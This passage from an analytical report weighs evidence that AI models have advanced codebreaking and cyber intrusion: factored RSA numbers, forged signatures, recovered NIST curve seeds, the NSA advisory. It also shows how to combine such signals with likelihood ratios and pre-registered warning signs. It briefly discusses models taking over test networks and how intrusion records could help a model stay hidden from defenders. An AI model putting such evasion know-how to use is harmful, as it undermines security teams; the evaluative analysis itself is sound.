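Outsiders have long suspected that top agencies could break the shorter keys. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues studied a related system, Diffie–Hellman key exchange. They estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could break one widely shared 1024-bit number a year. The budget RAND assumes for an OC5 operation would cover that. Nobody has confirmed that an agency built such a machine.

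The public has been catching up slowly. According to Scientific American, Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher then used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 sixteen days later. If an agency could break 1024-bit keys in 2015, it was still ahead of this public record 11 years later, because of its budget rather than a secret idea.

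A forgery in September is a clearer example. Schneier (2026) describes how researchers forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 processor core-years over five months. The attack works only on signatures that lack the formatting real systems normally add. The idea dates from 2007, so any agency willing to pay for the computing could have used it for most of the past 19 years.

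Google DeepMind's result, announced in early November, contained new ideas. In a few weeks, its AI agents and human cryptographers found a way past older protections on signatures and a cheaper way to factor many 1024-bit keys. 2048-bit keys remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that DeepMind cut the computing cost by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, a forgery would take about 46 days, and the owner of a well-defended system would probably notice.

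This result doesn't show whether states are still ahead of the public, because the NSA may have known both shortcuts for years, or neither. A 3.5-fold saving hardly matters to an agency that could already carry out the attack, but it might let a poorer state do so. AI could therefore narrow the gap between states before anyone can tell whether it has narrowed the gap between the richest agencies and the public. The cryptographers also guided the agents, so the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than if the agents had reached it by themselves.

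### Where the NSA's elliptic-curve seeds came from

Elliptic-curve cryptography is an alternative to RSA that uses much shorter keys. The US standards institute NIST published a set of curves for it in 2000, including P-256, which now protects much of the web. As the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains, the makers of each curve ran an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function and derived part of the curve from the output.

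This procedure was meant to show that nobody had rigged the curves, since a hash function can't practically be run backwards from a chosen curve to a seed. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them. If it had known of a rare weakness, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier relays the rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly generated them in 1997, died in early 2023. A $12,000 prize for recovering the original text went unclaimed for three years.

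On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had worked out how the seeds were generated in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from a sentence. Valsorda, who had announced the prize, reproduced the result.

This makes rigging much less plausible, because the clock provides far fewer starting points to search for a weak curve. If it counted whole seconds, for instance, a year would provide only about 32 million. A weakness affecting one curve in a billion would then have about a 3% chance of appearing in at least one of the resulting curves. A search could still have found a much more common weakness, but public researchers would also have had a better chance of finding it.

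The AI solved a 29-year-old puzzle about a state agency, but it didn't surpass the agency's mathematics, since the secret involved no advanced mathematics. The result is better evidence that AI can uncover secrets sooner, at least when the answer can be checked against public numbers. It also suggests that secrecy isn't a reliable sign of ability. Outsiders were suspicious of the unexplained numbers in both DES and the NIST curves, but the DES numbers concealed real knowledge while the curve numbers apparently concealed a routine shortcut.

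People have long suspected the NSA of putting backdoors in cryptographic standards. In the early 1990s, supporters of RSA claimed that the agency had put one in a rival signature standard, according to Koblitz and Menezes' *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. Such suspicions weren't always unreasonable. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 convinced most cryptographers that the NSA had planted a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual EC.

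### Did the NSA already know?

On 2 December the US government disclosed a more serious case. Three agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

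Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They didn't name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

Outsiders have had to infer the rest from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The NSA doesn't say this in its guidance, which lists larger curves and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. If Valsorda is right, the weakness also affects Curve25519, which an independent cryptographer designed without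 NSA seeds. The weakness therefore wouldn't be a planted backdoor, but the NSA might have discovered it long ago.

Wang (2026) argues in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that it did. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved methods, kept a larger curve and restored RSA. It also advised suppliers who hadn't yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much on switching. The official reason was the threat from quantum computers. Wang objects that quantum computers would threaten RSA too, so the special treatment of curves suggests that the NSA knew something about them.

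This pattern is weak evidence that the NSA was hiding a discovery. The agency had previously approved P-256 only for information up to the "Secret" level, and the 2015 list applied one standard to everything up to "Top Secret", so the NSA might have dropped P-256 anyway. It said it brought RSA back because old systems were staying in use longer than it had planned. That doesn't explain why the list accepted a lower security level for RSA than for the curves, but the agency could have made an inconsistent list without having a discovery to hide.

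If Wang is right, the NSA's lead lasted at least 11 years, longer than any lead in the table except the one in differential cryptanalysis. If not, two private companies made the discovery before the NSA did. Only people with access to classified information can tell which account is true. In either case, AI found something important that public cryptographers had missed, which is stronger evidence of original research than either the RSA or the seeds result.

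### What agencies get from the companies

An agency can benefit from a leading model without building one. Governments tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability before most outsiders could use it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report in The Register that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

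In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work on codebreaking at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. If the discoveries prompted that pause, the NSA knew of them roughly one to two months before the public heard anything, and the public still lacks the details.

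According to the same people, the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. It isn't clear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. A first look would give the agency a new kind of lead, in which a company makes the discovery but the state controls when others learn of it. The public would then find out only through an exception to this arrangement, a leak or a rival's discovery.

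Some outsiders suspected this before the announcement. On 25 November, a week before the government spoke, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the companies were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells" (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). But unfounded rumours were also circulating, so readers could not reliably tell which claims to believe.

It is much less clear how agencies use the models. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether the NSA runs their unreleased models itself, runs them without safeguards or runs them on secret networks. An agency may be able to give a model private source code, a stock of zero-days and records of which past intrusions defenders noticed. Those records could help a model most with staying hidden, where public tests suggest that models are weakest. The agency's trained operators and existing access to foreign networks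 would then help it use the model's work in an operation. An agency using a company's model could therefore be well ahead of the company at breaking into systems, even though it couldn't have built the model.

A state might not stay ahead of its rivals for long. Soghoian told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign AI companies would continue the work. One unnamed person estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to codebreaking, a discovery made in October 2026 could have a Chinese equivalent by January 2027. The gap might be longer for such difficult research, and a rival would also have to choose to work on the same problem.

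A rival agency that made the same discovery would have no reason to announce it, so the American lead could end without the public noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. A June order gives US agencies until 2030 to replace the methods that keep data secret in their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest, although NIST now plans an earlier timetable. These replacements can't protect data that an adversary has already recorded.

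## How can the signals be combined?

Each signal supports a fairly narrow conclusion, such as that GPT-6 Astra can exploit a hardened browser or take over an unmonitored network. An analyst has to combine these results to judge how close AI is to state-grade attacks on hardened targets. The usual mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Probability theory makes that mistake easier to spot, although the analyst still has to estimate the probabilities.

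### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a signal is. It is the probability of a result if AI has the capability, divided by the probability of the same result if AI lacks it. Suppose a model would pass some test 60% of the time if it could break into well-defended systems and 20% of the time if it couldn't. A pass has a ratio of 60/20, or 3. A result with a ratio of 1 is useless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against the capability.

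The ratio depends on the exact claim. It is enormous for the claim that AI can take over an unwatched company network, because a model that couldn't do so would be very unlikely to solve Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. The ratio is much closer to 1 for the claim that AI can hide in a watched network for months, since a model could easily have the first ability without the second.

To apply a ratio, the analyst converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%.

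### 87% or 50%?

The figures in this example are illustrative. An analyst starts at 20% and then sees three signals, each with a ratio of 3.

If the signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 27 and the odds become 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. If they overlap so much that their joint ratio is only 4, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50%.

For example, three signals could have a joint ratio of about 4. The first contributes its full ratio of 3. The second would also have a ratio of 3 by itself, but it is partly expected once the first is known, so it multiplies the joint ratio by only 1.2. The third multiplies it by about 1.1.

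| | Independent signals | Overlapping signals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| After the first signal | 43% | 43% |
| After the second | 69% | 47% |
| After the third | 87% | 50% |

The starting point matters too. Someone who began at 5% would end at 59% with independent signals and 17% with overlapping ones.

### Why the real signals overlap

Many of the results in discovery, exploit building and network attacks come from the same few models. Mythos Preview found flaws in well-tested code, built exploits for browsers and was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Astra did well on ExploitGym, in OpenAI's expert tests and on Zero Energy. These tasks also share skills, such as reading code, forming a guess about it and retrying after failure.

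Some signals are partly based on others. OpenAI cited Astra's ExploitBench scores when it rated the model Critical, so an analyst who treats the rating and the scores as separate evidence counts the scores twice. The NCSC's warning of 1 December was a response to Zero Energy, not a second result.

When combining the signals, it helps to check whether one explanation could fit all the results without state-grade skill. The best models may be excellent at finding and exploiting flaws when nobody opposes them, but poor at hiding from a security team. Such models would still do well on all the tests above, so once one of those results is known, the others do little to distinguish this explanation from state-grade skill.

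A success against live defenders would add much more evidence, because this explanation predicts failure. Data on how quickly brokers' exploits stop working would also add much more, because the data come from different people and don't depend on any developer's tests.

### When silence counts

A lack of reported attacks is evidence against attacks only to the extent that an attack would have been seen. Suppose the claim is that agencies already use AI for state-grade operations. In the earlier example of five secret attacks, the chance of hearing nothing for a year was 59%. With no attacks, silence would be certain (ignoring false reports). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.59, which lowers a 20% estimate that the claim is true to only about 13%.

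By contrast, if the public had a 95% chance of hearing about noisy attacks on hundreds of ordinary companies, silence would have a ratio of 0.05 and would lower the same estimate to about 1%.

Reporting delays make silence even weaker evidence. When Martin reported in late September that attacks hadn't risen, the rise that the NCSC later described may already have begun. If such a trend takes two to three months to become public, the silence in September was evidence about June and July, but hardly any evidence about September.

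Because of the lag, positive results also describe what AI could do at an earlier date. Astra came out about three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, so a 50% estimate based on them applies to September at the latest. The December estimate should be at least as high, because developers rarely lose a capability and OpenAI has since released a better model.

### How official bodies and forecasters combine the evidence

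The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published in November with the agency's annual review, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources to assess the threat up to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two of its main judgements: it is "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations, and attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as its power or water supply.

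In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, the agency expects attackers mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques rather than hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. That is a forecast of what attackers will choose to do, so it can be right even if models are capable of more.

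Outsiders can learn more from this assessment than from rereading the public tests, because it draws on evidence they can't see. For the same reason, they can't check how much weight the agency gave each source or whether it allowed for overlap between sources.

The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is much harder to use. Six senior officials from the alliance warned in June that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement gives no probability and doesn't define the transformation, so almost any later event would be consistent with it. It also isn't independent of the British warnings, because the head of the NCSC was one of the six officials.

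Structured forecasts have the opposite strengths. The forecasters usually lack secret evidence, but they answer a defined question with a number. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Its 67 forecasters made 327 forecasts. The last combined probability was 4%, and no such attack happened. This is a weak test of their judgement because the deadline was already close when that probability was recorded.

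The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at prediction) in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance of one by then. The causes they most often expected included cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

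The same survey asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Forecasts that depend on a scenario like this are useful because readers can work out in advance how an observation should change their estimate. The 2026 loss figure shouldn't much change an estimate of AI's ability to break into hardened targets, because the forecasters expected deception to drive much of the increase, and scams such as impersonating someone with a cloned voice don't require zero-days.

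### Forecasts that events overtook

| Forecast | What happened | How early |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | Astra, released in September 2026, took over Zero Energy without help | Four months before 2027 began, but only in a test |
| Anthropic researchers, May 2026: models like Mythos Preview widely available in six to 12 months | OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public in under four months | Two to eight months |
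| NCSC, June 2026: AI likely to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses rose from September 2026 | More than a year before 2028 began |

The first forecast comes from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which also said that skilled attackers would have to "remain in the loop". Whether the development it called "unlikely" has since happened depends on what "advanced" means and whether a simulated network counts. Even if it has happened, the forecast could still have been reasonable, because "unlikely" on the British scale means a chance of about 25–35%. The assessment also warned that "Technical surprise is likely."

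RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* relays the third forecast, which was correct because "by 2028" includes 2026. But a company that had planned around 2028 would have had about three months' warning instead of 18.

Some forecasts were more accurate, so a list of only the overtaken ones makes forecasters look too cautious. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading US AI companies to move from security level 2 to level 3 during 2026, which is close to where the *Financial Times*' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, the NCSC judged advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025, and no public case contradicts it. The disruption that RAND's forecasters thought improbable didn't occur. Forecasters seem to have erred mostly about how soon models would gain an ability,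 and less about how soon attackers would do serious damage with it.

### Writing a warning sign in advance

Many of these forecasts are hard to score because their wording leaves room for argument. For example, the NCSC's 2024 assessment said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. But attacks can also increase because of a war or a new criminal business model, and the assessment gave no threshold, so almost any bad year would qualify.

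The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question is a much better model. It set a deadline, listed the countries and industries that counted, gave examples of disruption (such as an outage of at least two hours) and specified who could attribute the attack to a state. It also excluded some cases, including pure espionage and attacks that defenders blocked. Its main weakness was that credible reports only had to describe the attack as "AI-enabled" or something similar, so an attack could have met that condition even if the hacker had only used a chatbot to polish one phishing email.

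A precise definition doesn't help if nobody can measure whether it has been met. Dean defines the top security level for model weights as a 95% chance of stopping an OC5 attempt to steal them in under two months. Checking this directly would require dozens of attacks with budgets of up to a billion dollars each.

A usable warning sign for hardened targets might look like this:

- Claim: AI can take over a hardened company network while defenders are watching it.
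- Event: a model that receives only a goal copies out a chosen file before the defenders remove it, in at least five of ten runs.
- Conditions: the network has every available fix and its normal protections on, and its human security team doesn't know when the attack will start.
- Judge: AISI or another government tester, using its own records.
- Exclusions: planted flaws, hints from people and results that only the developer has reported.
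- Deadline: 1 July 2027, plus three months for testers to publish what they finished by then.

This sign has three possible outcomes: AI passes the test, AI fails it, or nobody runs it. If nobody runs it, the estimate of how likely AI is to be able to break into well-defended systems should stay the same. Counting a missing test as a failure would lower the estimate without evidence.

The author should also write down beforehand how much success or failure would change the estimate. Suppose the model would succeed 75% of the time if the claim is true and 15% of the time if it is false. Success has a likelihood ratio of 75/15, or 5, and raises a 20% estimate to 56%. Failure has a likelihood ratio of 25/85, or about 0.29, and lowers the same estimate to 7%. Both ratios come from the same two probabilities, so an author who counts success as evidence for the claim must also count failure as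 evidence against it.

Sticking to a question's exact wording can produce results that seem wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this, because the models had already been released. Many readers would probably say that the suspension met the spirit of the question, but judging forecasts that way would also let forecasters excuse failed predictions.

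Publishing the sign on a dated page, or publishing its hash if the details are sensitive, stops anyone from quietly editing it later. If the sign turns out to be badly written, the author can publish a better one with a new date but should still score the old one as written.
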